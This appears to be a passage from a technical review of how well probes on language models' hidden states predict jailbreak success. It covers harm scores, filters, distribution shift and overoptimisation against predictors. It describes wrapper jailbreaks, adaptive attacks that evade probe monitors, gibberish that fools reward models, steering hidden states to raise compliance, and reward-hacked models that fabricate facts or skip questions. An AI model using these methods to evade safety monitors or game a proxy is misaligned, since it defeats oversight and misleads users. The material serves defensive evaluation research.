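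Mean pooling did badly for Liu and colleagues, who used hidden states from the prompt only. On a set of disguised harmful prompts, it was 33.2% accurate, about 60 percentage points below the last-token readout. They think averaging dilutes a signal concentrated near the end of the prompt. Dilution can't be the whole explanation, because a probe that always gave the more common correct answer would score at least 50%. The lower score suggests that the averaged hidden states shifted between training and test, making the probe systematically wrong. The best pooling method therefore depends on the text and the training data, and testers have to compare methods on their own task.

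Liu and colleagues also used a new classifier that read the hidden states of several layers at once, whereas each network that Xu and colleagues trained read one layer. To choose the layers, Liu and colleagues kept those whose probes separated harmful from benign prompts well, then recorded how each probe responded to harmful prompts altered in different ways. Starting with the best layer, they added another only if its probe's responses differed enough from those of the layers already chosen. For Qwen3-8B, this left eight layers, ranging from the 1st to the 32nd.

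The argument for combining layers is that they fail on different inputs. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, text added before a harmful prompt reduced detection mainly in the later layers, while text added after it mainly affected the middle ones. The exact selection seems to matter less, since replacing the chosen layers with a less suitable group lowered accuracy from 93.2% to 90.3%. However, Liu and colleagues don't report the best single layer's results on the same benchmarks, so it isn't clear how much combining layers helps on inputs that weren't optimised against the detector.

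Their classifier also separated harmful conversations from benign ones with 97.0% accuracy, without further training. It still read only the last token's hidden states, which can contain information from all the earlier turns.

*N-GLARE* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) instead follows how the hidden states change over a conversation. It records the last token's hidden states just before each of the model's turns and averages them within a lower, a middle and an upper group of layers. Each group's averages form a path through the space of hidden states. The method uses ordinary conversations to estimate the region where benign hidden states usually lie. At each step of a path, it measures the angle between the path's direction and the direction that leads straight out of this region.

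The final score compares the angles in jailbreak conversations with those in benign ones, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. Across more than 40 models and 20 red-teaming strategies, Lin and colleagues found that the method ranked models much as conventional red teaming did, but with less than 1% of the tokens. It rates a whole model but doesn't give a success probability for any one input. A probe that scores individual conversations needs a label for each turn, which Jao and Lampinen derive from the judge scores of later turns.

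## Does a score for harmful intent also predict success, and do predictions hold for new attacks?

Many published detectors are trained on labels for whether the request is harmful or whether the input is an attack, which are easier to collect than judged replies. The table uses the earlier pancake example to show how both labels differ from attack success.

| Input | Harmful request | Attack wording | Harmful reply |
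|---|---|---|---|
| A question about bicycle repair | No | No | No |
| The bicycle question inside jailbreak wording | No | Yes | No |
| A plain pancake request, refused | Yes | No | No |
| A plain pancake request, answered | Yes | No | Yes |
| A pancake request inside jailbreak wording, refused | Yes | Yes | No |
| A pancake request inside jailbreak wording, answered | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Many tests compare ordinary questions with attacks that carry harmful requests. A detector can reach a high AUROC on these tests by tracking either the harmful request or the attack wording. The tests don't measure whether it can tell successful attacks from failed ones, which a success predictor has to do.

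### What detectors with other labels measure

*Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) trained a classifier on the internal states produced by prompts labelled benign or jailbreak in a public collection. The two groups were easy to separate even in early layers, and the paper interprets this as a sign that the model encodes adversarial intent soon after receiving the input. The labels don't record whether any of the jailbreak prompts worked. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) detects jailbreak attempts from how uncertain the model's intermediate layers are about the next token, and states that detecting success is out of scope.

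The separation between harmful and harmless prompts in early layers may not reflect intent. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) found that an early-layer probe distinguished two harmless collections of text (AUROC 0.866) better than it distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones (0.643). The paper concludes that this probe largely detects topic.

A perfect attack detector would still be poor at predicting which attacks succeed, because it would give every attack the same high score. Its AUROC for telling successful attacks from failed ones would be 0.5. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) analysed a red-teaming challenge in which the success rate ranged from 9.4% to 17.2% across seven families of attack, so treating every detected attack as a success would have been wrong more than 80% of the time in each family.

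A good harm score can also miss attacks entirely. A second probe in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, on a middle layer, separated harmful from benign prompts with an AUROC of 0.933 and blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful prompts. At the same threshold, it blocked none of 300 prompts from an adaptive attack, which adjusts to the defence. The highest score among these prompts was −10.5, below the threshold of −5.2.

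### Matched requests with and without attack wording

In their audit, Luo and colleagues separate the three labels by changing one thing at a time. They took 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests from JailbreakBench and wrote each both plainly and inside a wrapper, which is fixed jailbreak wording placed around the request. They divided the requests equally among five wrappers and used the same five for harmful and harmless requests, so a score can't identify a harmful request just by detecting a wrapper.

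Luo and colleagues compute their harm score from attention weights, which the model computes from its hidden states. They insert three learned vectors near the start of the input and measure how much attention the last token gives them in selected parts of the model. A set of decision trees then turns these measurements into a score between 0 and 1. Without this fixed reading point, a wrapper would change where the signal comes from as well as the content. They trained the score on 1,000 safe and 1,000 harmful prompts from another collection, BeaverTails, and froze it before the audit.

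Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct then answered all 400 prompts without the inserted vectors, always choosing its top-scoring token. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, judged the replies.

| Measure | Plain | Wrapped |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies to the 100 harmful requests | 5 | 27 |
| AUROC for harmful against harmless requests | 0.936 | 0.803 |
| AUROC for successes against failures among harmful requests | 0.128 | 0.220 |

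Wrapping made the harmful requests more than five times as likely to succeed, while the score became worse at identifying them as harmful. Among the wrapped harmful requests, the 27 that succeeded tended to have lower scores than the 73 that failed. Across all 1,971 pairs of one success and one failure, the success had the higher score in only about 22% (95% interval 10.9% to 34.3%), compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

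One likely reason for the reversal is that the harm score and the model's refusals depend on some of the same features. If the model refuses when those features are strong, most of the harmful requests it complies with will have weak features and therefore low harm scores. This would produce a reversal even without an attack, and the plain requests show one, though with only five successes. Luo and colleagues hypothesise that wrappers weaken the features the score relies on and separately change the processes that govern compliance, but the audit doesn't identify the cause.

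Inverting the score would give an AUROC of 0.780 on the wrapped harmful requests, but this works only if the tester already knows that every request is harmful. Harmless requests also get low harm scores, so a filter using the inverted score would block them first.

### How far the reversal extends

The result held when Luo and colleagues used five random replies to each prompt instead of one, with an outcome AUROC between 0.202 and 0.252, depending on how they defined success. A second judge, Qwen3-14B, counted only 14 successes, all among the original 27, and the AUROC stayed at 0.220. Four other measures of the model's internal signals gave AUROCs between 0.145 and 0.248. One of these uses the hidden state at each layer to estimate the model's tendency to refuse, so the problem isn't limited to attention weights.

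The choice of wrapper accounts for part of the reversal. Three of the five wrappers produced only two successes each, so the other two produced 21 of the 27 successes. When Luo and colleagues adjusted for differences between wrappers, the AUROC rose to 0.333, which is still below chance.

The Llama-based score didn't usefully rank successful attacks above failed ones on two other models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave only 10 harmful replies to the same wrapped requests, and the score's outcome AUROC was 0.163, where guessing would give 0.5. Mistral-7B-Instruct gave 70 harmful replies, but it had already complied with 68 of the plain requests, and the AUROC was 0.491. Recomputing the score from each model's own attention weights didn't produce a useful positive ranking either.

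Luo and colleagues also tested seven published attack methods on Llama, using two judges. Of the 14 results, six were clearly below chance and none was clearly above it. Some of the others were close to 0.5, and for one method the AUROC was 0.35 with one judge and 0.54 with the other. These tests all draw on the same pool of 200 requests, and Luo and colleagues estimate that the 14 results and nine others from different models amount to about 2.5 independent ones. The evidence for a reversal is therefore good for Llama with these wrappers and weaker elsewhere, but none of the 23 results supports using the harm score to predict success.

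Llama Guard, which reads the text of the prompt, didn't show the same reversal. Its flags separated harmful from harmless requests well but had an outcome AUROC of 0.507 on the wrapped requests. On 350 prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection of more naturally worded adversarial prompts, its outcome AUROC was 0.625, compared with 0.359 for the harm score.

### What the reversal does to a filter

Luo and colleagues also tested the harm score as a filter. They set its threshold on harmless prompts, aiming to block 5% of them, and it blocked 5.7% of a separate set. On the 100 wrapped harmful requests, it gave these results:

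| | Blocked | Admitted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that fail | 31 | 42 | 73 |
| Attacks that succeed | 4 | 23 | 27 |
| All attacks | 35 | 65 | 100 |

The filter blocks 42.5% of the failed attacks, which the model would have refused anyway, but only 14.8% of the successful ones. Without the filter, 27% of the prompts get a harmful reply. Of the 65 prompts the filter lets through, 23 (35.4%) get one.

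The filter reduces the number of harmful replies from 27 to 23, so the higher percentage doesn't mean that it makes the model more dangerous. Randomly blocking 5.7% of all inputs would stop one or two of the 27 successful attacks on average, so the filter stops about 2.6 times as many while blocking the same share of harmless prompts. The percentage rises because the filter removes many failed attacks from a set in which every request is harmful. If the 100 wrapped harmless requests are added to the set, the share of replies that are harmful rises only from 13.5% to about 14.2%. In traffic that is almost entirely harmless, that share would fall, because the filter would remove about 15% of the harmful replies but only about 6% of the prompts.

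A stricter threshold blocks more attacks but makes the imbalance worse. When the threshold is set to block a nominal 10% of harmless prompts, the filter blocks 59 of the 73 failed attacks and 8 of the 27 successful ones. Of the 33 attacks it admits, 19 succeed.

Luo and colleagues attribute 24% of the successful attacks that the filter admits at the 5% threshold to the reversed ranking. They attribute 53% to requests that the filter would have missed even without a wrapper, and the other 23% to the general drop in scores that wrappers cause. If the filter had blocked successful and failed attacks at the same 35% rate, it would have stopped about nine successful ones, five more than it did.

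### Training on outcomes instead

The low outcome AUROC could mean that the model's internal signals contain no useful information about success. Luo and colleagues tested this by training a new readout on the same internal measurements, with the judge's verdicts as labels. They used cross-validation, which divides the data into parts called folds and tests the readout on each fold after training it on the others. They kept all versions of a request in the same fold.

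The new readout reached an AUROC of 0.930 on the wrapped harmful requests, compared with 0.220 for the harm score. Both come from the same kind of measurement, so the training labels made most of the difference. If a filter used the new readout to block the same number of these attacks, 4 of the 65 prompts it admitted (6.2%) would succeed. This comparison includes only harmful requests, so it doesn't show how many harmless ones the filter would block.

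A readout can also do well by learning which wrappers tend to work. Luo and colleagues tested this by comparing the readout with a simple baseline that used each wrapper's success rate. The baseline's AUROC was 0.156 lower. When they left one wrapper out of training and tested on it, the readout still reached an AUROC of 0.875 (95% interval 0.800 to 0.939), so some of what it learned carried over to wording it hadn't trained on.

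On WildJailbreak, the readout reached 0.725. Luo and colleagues appear to have retrained it on part of that collection and tested it on the rest, so the result shows that the task is harder there but doesn't show that a readout trained on the five wrappers transfers. A classifier using only the prompts' words reached 0.651. The advantage of internal signals was 0.077, with an interval from 0.016 to 0.139.

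The readout's performance also depends more on the choice of judge than the reversal does. With Qwen3-14B as the judge, the readout's AUROC on the wrapped requests fell to 0.883. There were only 14 successes, too few to show whether the readout could distinguish between individual requests or only between effective and ineffective wrappers.

### Ranking, calibration and thresholds under distribution shift

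Distribution shift means that the inputs a score is used on differ from those in its training data. The score can then fail in three separate ways. It can stop ranking inputs correctly, become miscalibrated, or make a fixed threshold unreliable, so that a filter set to block 5% of harmless prompts blocks far more or far fewer.

If a shift adds 0.3 to every score, the order of the inputs and the AUROC stay the same, but the scores are now 0.3 too high as probabilities. A threshold that flagged 5% of harmless prompts before the shift might now flag half of them. A tester who measures only AUROC would miss this, and one who measures only accuracy at the old threshold might conclude that the score no longer predicts anything.

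Luo and colleagues measured the three separately for a version of their harm score that uses all parts of the model's attention. The label is whether the request is harmful, not whether it succeeds. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, where 1 is perfect. The last column shows F1 after they moved the threshold using labelled examples from the new inputs.

| Test inputs | AUROC | Calibration error | F1, original threshold | F1, moved threshold |
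|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same source as training | 0.985 | 0.045 | 0.925 | 0.937 |
| English round-trip translation | 0.987 | 0.041 | 0.950 | 0.950 |
| Paraphrases | 0.858 | 0.203 | 0.734 | 0.769 |
| Chinese translation | 0.802 | 0.247 | 0.731 | 0.719 |
| French translation | 0.778 | 0.232 | 0.688 | 0.749 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.850 | 0.366 | 0.559 | 0.664 |

On WildJailbreak, the ranking got worse but remained useful. Calibration error rose about eightfold, and F1 fell by 0.366. Part of the fall in F1 comes from a change in the share of harmful prompts, which affects F1 and calibration but not AUROC. When Luo and colleagues gave harmful and harmless prompts equal weight, a threshold from the original source gave an F1 of 0.790, close to the best possible value of 0.796.

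Calibration is sometimes easy to repair with Platt scaling, which fits two numbers that rescale a score into a probability. When fitted on data from the original source, it cut the calibration error from 0.045 to 0.009 on that source and from 0.366 to 0.146 on WildJailbreak. But on the round-trip translations, where the score was already well calibrated, it raised the error from 0.041 to 0.171. Rescaling also can't fix a score that ranks inputs badly, because it leaves their order unchanged.

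A threshold set only on harmless prompts can flag too few prompts. Luo and colleagues set a threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. On WildJailbreak, it flagged 0.2% of the harmless prompts and 3% of the harmful ones, while the best threshold would have caught 25% of the harmful ones.

The type of readout affects how well the ranking holds up on shifted inputs. Logistic regression, a linear support vector machine and the decision trees all reached an AUROC of about 0.98 on the original source, which gave a tester no reason to prefer one. Across the shifted inputs, they averaged 0.55, 0.64 and 0.75 respectively.

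Some tests of distribution shift measure the wrong label, as some detectors do. When Luo and colleagues applied simple text encodings to only the harmful prompts, the harm score appeared to hold up, with AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.89. When they encoded the harmless prompts too, its AUROC fell to between 0.50 and 0.52, no better than guessing. On the first test, a statistic for how evenly the characters were distributed reached an AUROC of at least 0.997 without a language model, because the test measured whether the text was encoded rather than whether the request was harmful.

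### Success predictors on unseen attack methods

*What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (Kirch, Weisser and colleagues, 2025) tests success predictors on a much wider range of attacks. It reports a dataset of 10,800 attempts, of which 10,500 come from applying 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests. The other 300 may be the requests without any attack. Five open models, with about 3 to 8 billion parameters each, answered the prompts, and an automatic judge labelled each reply.

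For every model, Kirch and colleagues trained three kinds of probe: a logistic probe, a small neural network and a small transformer, the type of network that language models use. Each probe used the last prompt token's hidden states, averaged over all layers. They balanced the data so that half the attempts were successes, then randomly split it into 80% for training and 20% for testing. A probe that always gave the same answer would therefore be right about half the time.

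A second experiment covered the ten most successful attack methods. For each method, a probe trained on the other nine predicted which attempts with that method would succeed. The last column of the table gives the range of mean accuracies across the three kinds of probe.

| Model | Success rate of the best attack | Accuracy on known methods | Mean accuracy in the held-out experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
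| Gemma-7b-it | 35% | At least 70% | 47–61% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 40% | Over 80% | 55–62% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 14% | Over 80% | 55–64% |
| Ministral-8B-Instruct | Over 90% | Over 80% | 74–79% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | Over 60% | At least 70% | 41–51% |

Accuracy on individual held-out methods often fell below 50%. The means in the last column appear to include one result on known methods, so the means for held-out methods alone are probably a little lower. Probes for Ministral, which Kirch and colleagues describe as a model without safety fine-tuning, transferred better than those for the other models. They conclude that different attack methods work through different features of the prompt, although they don't rule out a shared feature that their probes couldn't detect.

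The results on known methods need some caution because the split was random, so the same requests and methods appear in both training and test data. A probe could score above 50% just by identifying the method, since some methods succeed far more often than others. On Ministral, the median method succeeded 26% of the time and the best over 90%. Identifying the request could also help if some requests succeed under many methods.

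The held-out results are also harder to interpret than they look, because each test appears to use all 300 attempts with the method left out of training, so successes no longer make up half the data. On Llama-3.2-3B, no method succeeded more than 14% of the time, so always predicting failure would be right at least 86% of the time, which is far more accurate than the probes were.

But low accuracy doesn't prove that the probes ranked the attempts poorly. Suppose a new method succeeds on 60 of 300 requests, and the probe gives every success a higher score than every failure. If all 300 scores are above the 0.5 threshold, the probe predicts 300 successes and is right only 20% of the time, even though its AUROC is 1. This error is plausible here because the probes were trained on data in which half the attempts succeeded. Kirch and colleagues report accuracy for these tests rather than AUROC,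 so it isn't clear how much of the failure came from poor ranking and how much from the threshold.

### Why the two transfer results differ

Kirch and colleagues found poor transfer, while the readout that Luo and colleagues trained reached an AUROC of 0.875 on an unseen wrapper. The difference between accuracy and AUROC may explain part of this gap. Luo and colleagues' readout could have ranked attempts well but had a badly placed threshold, which would lower its accuracy without changing its AUROC.

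The definition of a new attack probably matters more. The five wrappers are all fixed templates that surround an intact request with instructions, so a readout trained on four of them can learn a good deal that applies to the fifth. The 35 methods are much more varied. For example, some respell the request, while others put many sample exchanges before it. A probe trained on one kind of attack may learn little about how another kind changes the hidden states. Luo and colleagues limit their claim to wrappers like these five.

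Repeated requests are an unlikely explanation. In the audit, each request appeared in only one wrapper, so leaving out a wrapper also left out the wrapped versions of its requests. The other study used the same 300 requests with every method, so its probes could have learned which requests usually succeed. That should have made transfer easier, but the probes did badly.

The studies also used different judges and internal signals, and no experiment has varied these one at a time. The 0.875 figure is based on 27 successes, most of them from two wrappers, so the true transfer may be better or worse. The results support using a success predictor on variations of the attacks it was trained on, but they give little reason to trust it on a different kind of attack without collecting new replies and verdicts.

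### The same attack under a different system prompt

Success can change even when the request and the attack stay the same. Most chat applications begin the input with a system prompt, which gives the model a role or general instructions. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, call the condition that such earlier context creates an "operational state". They tested three attacks on seven open models, with the default set-up and with five system prompts that described personality types and did not mention safety.

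In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one personality raised the attack success rate above the default. The largest rise was on Llama-2-7B, where one attack went from 2% to 58% when the system prompt described a conscientious person. A personality could also lower the rate, and a different attack on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 54% to 2%. The size of the change depends heavily on the requests. When Park and colleagues used two other request collections, the attack with the largest rise never succeeded on Llama-2-7B under any of the system prompts. For those tests, they also switched to a simpler judge that looks for refusal phrases.

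If the system prompt changes but the user's message doesn't, a harm score computed only from the message stays the same, whereas a success predictor can in principle change because it uses hidden states computed after the system prompt.

Park and colleagues trained a logistic probe on Llama-2-13B's hidden states under one attack. They used 300 requests, 50 in each of the six states, and took the hidden state at the last input token. The probe separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.971 at an early layer, 0.976 at a middle layer and 0.974 at a late layer.

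These figures probably overstate how well the probe would do on new requests. Park and colleagues used five folds and describe them as stratified, which means that each contains about the same share of successes. They don't mention keeping the six versions of a request together. If the versions were spread at random, the chance that a test example had at least one other version of the same request in the training data is about

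1 − (1/5)^5 = 0.9997

On average, four of the other five versions of a test request would be in the training data, so the same requests very likely appeared in both training and test data. If some requests succeed under several system prompts, the probe could do well by identifying the request. The reported success rates imply only 56 successes among the 300 examples, so a few such requests could affect the result considerably.

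Park and colleagues made the test harder by replacing the personality prompts with 15 role descriptions that users had shared online, such as tutor or data analyst. The AUROC fell to 0.890, compared with 0.943 for a probe trained and tested on the role descriptions. They acknowledge that the probe may partly rely on wording specific to each set of prompts. The attack was the same, and the requests appear to have been the same 50, so the 0.890 measures transfer to new system prompts but not to new requests or attacks.

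## What happens to a prediction when inputs are chosen to raise it?

A success predictor can be accurate on ordinary inputs but badly wrong on inputs chosen by a search for high predictions. On ordinary inputs, its overestimates and underestimates tend to cancel out, but the search keeps the overestimates and discards the underestimates.

### Selection favours both true values and errors

Each prediction is the sum of two parts:

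prediction = true value + error

The arithmetic is simplest in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). A logistic probe computes a number z on this scale, then converts it to a probability. Log-odds of 0 correspond to a success probability of 0.5. An input can get a high prediction because its true value is high, because its error is high, or both, so choosing the highest prediction favours inputs with high true values and inputs with high errors.

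Suppose a tester has 1,000 candidate inputs whose true log-odds follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The errors follow the same distribution and are independent of the true values. The predictions then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 1,000 standard normal values averages about 3.24, so the highest prediction averages

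3.24 × 1.41 ≈ 4.6

True values and errors vary equally, so on average each contributes half of the chosen input's predicted log-odds. Of the predicted 4.6, about 2.3 is the true value and 2.3 is error. The predictor therefore gives a probability of 0.99 for an input whose real chance of success is about 0.91.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for normally distributed values and errors:

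expected true value = average true value + (prediction − average prediction) × V / (V + E)

V is the variance of the true values and E is the variance of the errors. If the errors have twice the standard deviation of the true values, E is four times V, and only a fifth of the rise in the prediction is real.

The predictor in the example is still useful. It puts 75% of random pairs in the right order, and the input it selects is much more likely to succeed than a typical one. But the same error can be far more misleading for a model that rarely gives harmful replies. If the true log-odds average −5 instead of 0, a typical input succeeds about 0.7% of the time. The input with the highest prediction out of 1,000 has a predicted chance of about 40% and a real chance of about 6%.

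Calibration can fix this kind of error. In the first example, halving every prediction makes the predictor calibrated, and the winner's prediction falls to 2.3, which matches its average true value. This works only if the candidates come from the same source as the calibration data. The calibration set also needs enough inputs with very high predictions, but a set of 1,000 contains only a few.

Under Gao and colleagues' rule, the true value always rises with the prediction, although more slowly. The true value can instead fall if errors are rare but very large. Suppose one input in 1,000 has an error of 10 and all the others have none. The input with the highest prediction among 100 candidates then has an average true value of about 2.3, but among 1,000 candidates the average is only about 1.4. The larger set usually contains at least one input with the large error, and such an input has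 the highest prediction even if its true value is ordinary.

### Following a gradient

Choosing among random candidates raises the prediction slowly. In the first example, going from 1,000 candidates to a million raises the highest prediction only from 4.6 to about 6.9. Using the gradient is much more efficient. For each number in the input, the gradient gives the direction and rate at which the prediction would change if that number increased slightly. A search can move every number in the direction that raises the prediction, recompute the gradient and repeat.

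Changes chosen to raise a prediction can move it much further than random changes of the same size because hidden states contain so many numbers. Suppose a linear probe is applied to a hidden state with 5,120 numbers, as in MiniGPT-4, and its weights are all the same size, some positive and some negative. Moving one number by a small fixed amount then changes the prediction by one unit, up or down. If every number moves by that amount in a random direction, most of the effects cancel, and the prediction typically changes by about √5,120 ≈ 72 units. If every number moves in the direction that raises the prediction, it rises by 5,120 units, which random changes would almost never achieve.

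Such a combination can also be unlike anything in the training data. The numbers in real hidden states vary together in certain patterns, and the training labels show only how those patterns relate to success. For other combinations, the probe's output depends on weights that the data barely constrained. The gradient also depends on those weights, so following it can accumulate errors that a test on ordinary inputs would never reveal.

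A feature that predicts well within the training data can also fail outside it. Gao and colleagues give the example of a model trained on data in which longer answers are always better. The model may learn to favour length without limit, even though extra length eventually stops helping. A success predictor could make the same mistake if the successful attacks in its training data happened to be long.

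Adaptive attackers can likewise fool monitors that read hidden states.

### Evidence from reward models

The most detailed measurements of this problem come from studies of reward models, which score a language model's replies by predicting how much people will like them. Developers use these scores to train language models. A reward model is a proxy for people's preferences, much as a success predictor is a proxy for measured attack success.

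Gao and colleagues needed many more preference labels than people could cheaply supply, so they treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. They trained smaller models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to reproduce its preference labels. When they optimised replies to raise a small model's score, that score kept rising, but the large model's score rose at first and then fell.

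They measured the amount of optimisation with KL divergence, which is zero when the optimised replies have the same distribution as the original ones and grows as the two move apart. When the search simply picks the best of n replies, they approximate the divergence by

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

With d as the square root of KL, the change in the true score followed

change in true score = d(α − βd)

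The constants α and β depend on the reward model. The true score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using searches over up to 1,000 replies, and it then predicted the results of searches over up to 60,000. They think the fall comes mainly from replies outside the reward model's training data, because independent noise of the kind in the worked example can't make the true score fall. Larger reward models and more training data both helped.

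*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar pattern in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, repeatedly retraining the reward model on new feedback slows the problem, but each round helps less than the last.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, work out how much true reward a given amount of preference data can support. In their theoretical model, the true rewards of possible replies are independent normal values with standard deviation σ, and the gain can't exceed

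σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2rM))

K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons in the training data, and r is the share of all possible replies that are relevant to a given prompt. K limits the gain when there is little optimisation, but with a lot of optimisation the training data limits it, and searching harder can't raise it further. For the best of 1,000 replies, KL is about 5.9, which gives a limit of 3.4 standard deviations, close to the 3.24 that the worked example would reach with an error-free predictor.

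More training data raises the highest achievable true reward very slowly. Aouad and colleagues trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons from a much larger reward model and recorded the highest true reward reached by optimising against each one. With M as the number of comparisons, this peak closely followed the square root of ln M, which grows by only 40% over that 500-fold range. For their smallest reward models, ln M without the square root fitted about equally well, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth.

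In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the improvement in a proxy score is real. They put the proxy and the true reward on the same scale and calculated

share not backed by true reward = 1 − (rise in true reward / rise in proxy reward)

In the worked example, this share is 1 − 2.3/4.6 = 0.5. Wang and colleagues found shares between 0.41 and 0.66 after 600 steps of reinforcement learning. In one run, the share rose from 0.07 at step 50 to 0.39 at step 600, because the proxy kept improving after the true reward had levelled off.

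The true reward didn't collapse, which Wang and colleagues attribute to a penalty that kept the language model close to its starting point. This is compatible with the results of Gao and colleagues, who mostly trained without that penalty and found that adding it acted like stopping training early. Wang and colleagues trained small language models, with about 1 to 2 billion parameters, and used the average of two larger reward models as the true reward.

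Their experiment also shows that accuracy is a poor guide to which errors optimisation will find. Two of the proxy reward models were each 79.8% accurate on comparisons outside their training data. Language models trained against one of them made up details about nonexistent laws, books and companies in 97% to 100% of tests. Those trained against the other did not answer 67% to 98% of ordinary factual questions, and usually explained how to look up the answer instead. Two equally accurate success predictors could likewise lead a search to very different mistakes.

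The comparison with reward models is limited because they are large networks that score finished replies, and most success predictors are not. Selecting for high scores favours errors in both, but the size of the effect has to be measured for each predictor and each kind of search.

### Three possible outcomes

When a search raises the predicted probability of success, one of three things may have happened to the input.

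| Outcome | Harmful replies to the original request | Request still intact? |
|---|---|---|
| Real success rises with the prediction | More frequent | Yes |
| Only the prediction rises | No more frequent | Yes |
| The input stops being a meaningful request | Usually none | No |

In the pancake example, a search might find a wording that gets a working recipe more often. It might also find one that resembles earlier successful attacks but still gets a refusal, or a string of word fragments that no longer contains a request. These outcomes often occur in combination. In the worked example, about half of the rise in log-odds reflects a real increase in attack success.

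The third outcome can be extreme. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) optimised meaningless text to score highly on a reward model that ranked first on a public benchmark. Answers written by GPT-5 scored 17.5 on average, while two kinds of optimised gibberish averaged 33.6 and 43.8. All 800 samples of the second kind outscored the GPT-5 answer to the same prompt. Random strings of tokens averaged −3.4, so the reward model didn't give high scores to all unfamiliar text. The high-scoring strings are presumably so rare that random sampling would have been unlikely to find them. The search used only the reward model's scores, so an attacker doesn't always need a gradient to find such errors.

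To tell the outcomes apart, the tester stops the search at several points, samples new replies to the current input, and compares the prediction with the share of replies that are harmful, judged against the original request. If both rise, the search is finding real weaknesses. If the success rate stays flat, the tester can check whether the replies still address the request. Refusals of the original request suggest that only the prediction has risen, while confused or unrelated replies suggest that the request has been lost.

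The replies have to be new because choosing by measured success has the same problem as choosing by predicted success. If 1,000 inputs all have a success probability of 0.2 and the tester samples ten replies to each, there is a 58% chance that at least one input gets seven or more harmful replies. That input would look like a strong attack, but it would succeed only about 20% of the time in a second test.

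The judge also has to see the original request. A judge that treats every reply except a refusal as a success could include a confused answer to gibberish. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the human labellers saw the unaltered request next to each reply, so strange wording in the attack couldn't change what they were looking for.

Ideally, the judge should also differ from the one that supplied the predictor's training labels. Otherwise, the predictor may have learned the judge's mistakes, and the search may find inputs whose replies trigger them. *A Coin Flip for Safety* describes two ways attacks can unintentionally exploit a judge. Some use the judge's verdicts to guide the search, and others sample up to 10,000 replies and keep the one the judge rates most harmful. It found that popular attacks of the second kind benefit disproportionately from replies the judge wrongly labels harmful. The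 best protection is to have people label a small set of the final replies.

### Testing for causes by shifting hidden states

To test whether the features behind a prediction contribute to success, Kirch and colleagues changed the hidden states directly and checked whether the replies changed. They sent 100 plain harmful requests to the five open models. As the models wrote their replies, the researchers used the success predictors they had trained on 35 attack methods to shift the hidden states towards either predicted success or predicted failure.

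For a linear probe, the direction that raises the prediction fastest is the same for every hidden state. For a nonlinear probe, such as a small neural network, this direction depends on the hidden state, so Kirch and colleagues followed the probe's gradient. The table gives the average share of requests that the models complied with, which was 21.0% without any shift.

| Probe | Shift towards success | Shift towards failure |
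|---|---|---|
| Small neural network | 41.0% | 4.8% |
| Linear | 27.8% | 15.2% |
| Transformer | 24.4% | 12.8% |

Compliance moved in the predicted direction in all six cases. The small neural network had by far the largest effect in both directions, nearly doubling compliance when used to raise it and cutting it by more than three quarters when used to lower it. The transformer is also nonlinear but raised compliance less than the linear probe did, so nonlinearity alone isn't enough to produce a larger effect. The linear probe's upward effect is uncertain because the reported margins on the unshifted and linear results are about six points each.

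A large enough shift can also damage a model, which may then comply less because it can't write a useful answer. Kirch and colleagues therefore chose shifts that left the models' scores almost unchanged on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. They also required at least 90% of the replies to pass a simple grammar check, and their judge didn't count incoherent replies as successes.

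These checks rule out severe damage. They don't show whether a shift towards failure also makes a model refuse harmless requests, and up to a tenth of the replies could still have been incoherent. That many incoherent replies could account for the linear probe's fall of 5.8 points, but not for the small network's fall of 16.2. Kirch and colleagues checked only coherence in their extra experiments on other layers and with single-layer probes, so those results are weaker evidence.

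The main results suggest that the probes, especially the small neural network, detect something that affects compliance. If they had relied only on features with no influence on the replies, shifting those features should have made little difference. General disruption is also an unlikely explanation, because it wouldn't normally raise compliance when the shift is in one direction and lower it when the shift is in the other.

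But this doesn't show that ordinary jailbreaks work by producing the same changes. The probes were trained on the hidden states of the last prompt token, while the shifts were applied to every token of the prompt and the reply. Each shift also changes thousands of numbers at once, and perhaps only some of them matter. The same judge labelled the training data and the shifted replies, so its errors could explain part of the effect, although it largely agreed with a second judge on how often different attacks succeeded.

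The results are also compatible with the probes' poor accuracy on new attack methods, because a feature can influence compliance even if a particular attack changes a different one.

### Why a real input is harder to find

Someone with white-box access can set a hidden state to any value, but a user can only choose an input and let the model compute the hidden states. There are far fewer possible prompts than possible hidden states. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 prompts of 20 tokens. If each of the 4,096 numbers in one of Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states could take only two values, there would be about 10^1,233 possible states. 20-token prompts could produce only a tiny fraction of them.

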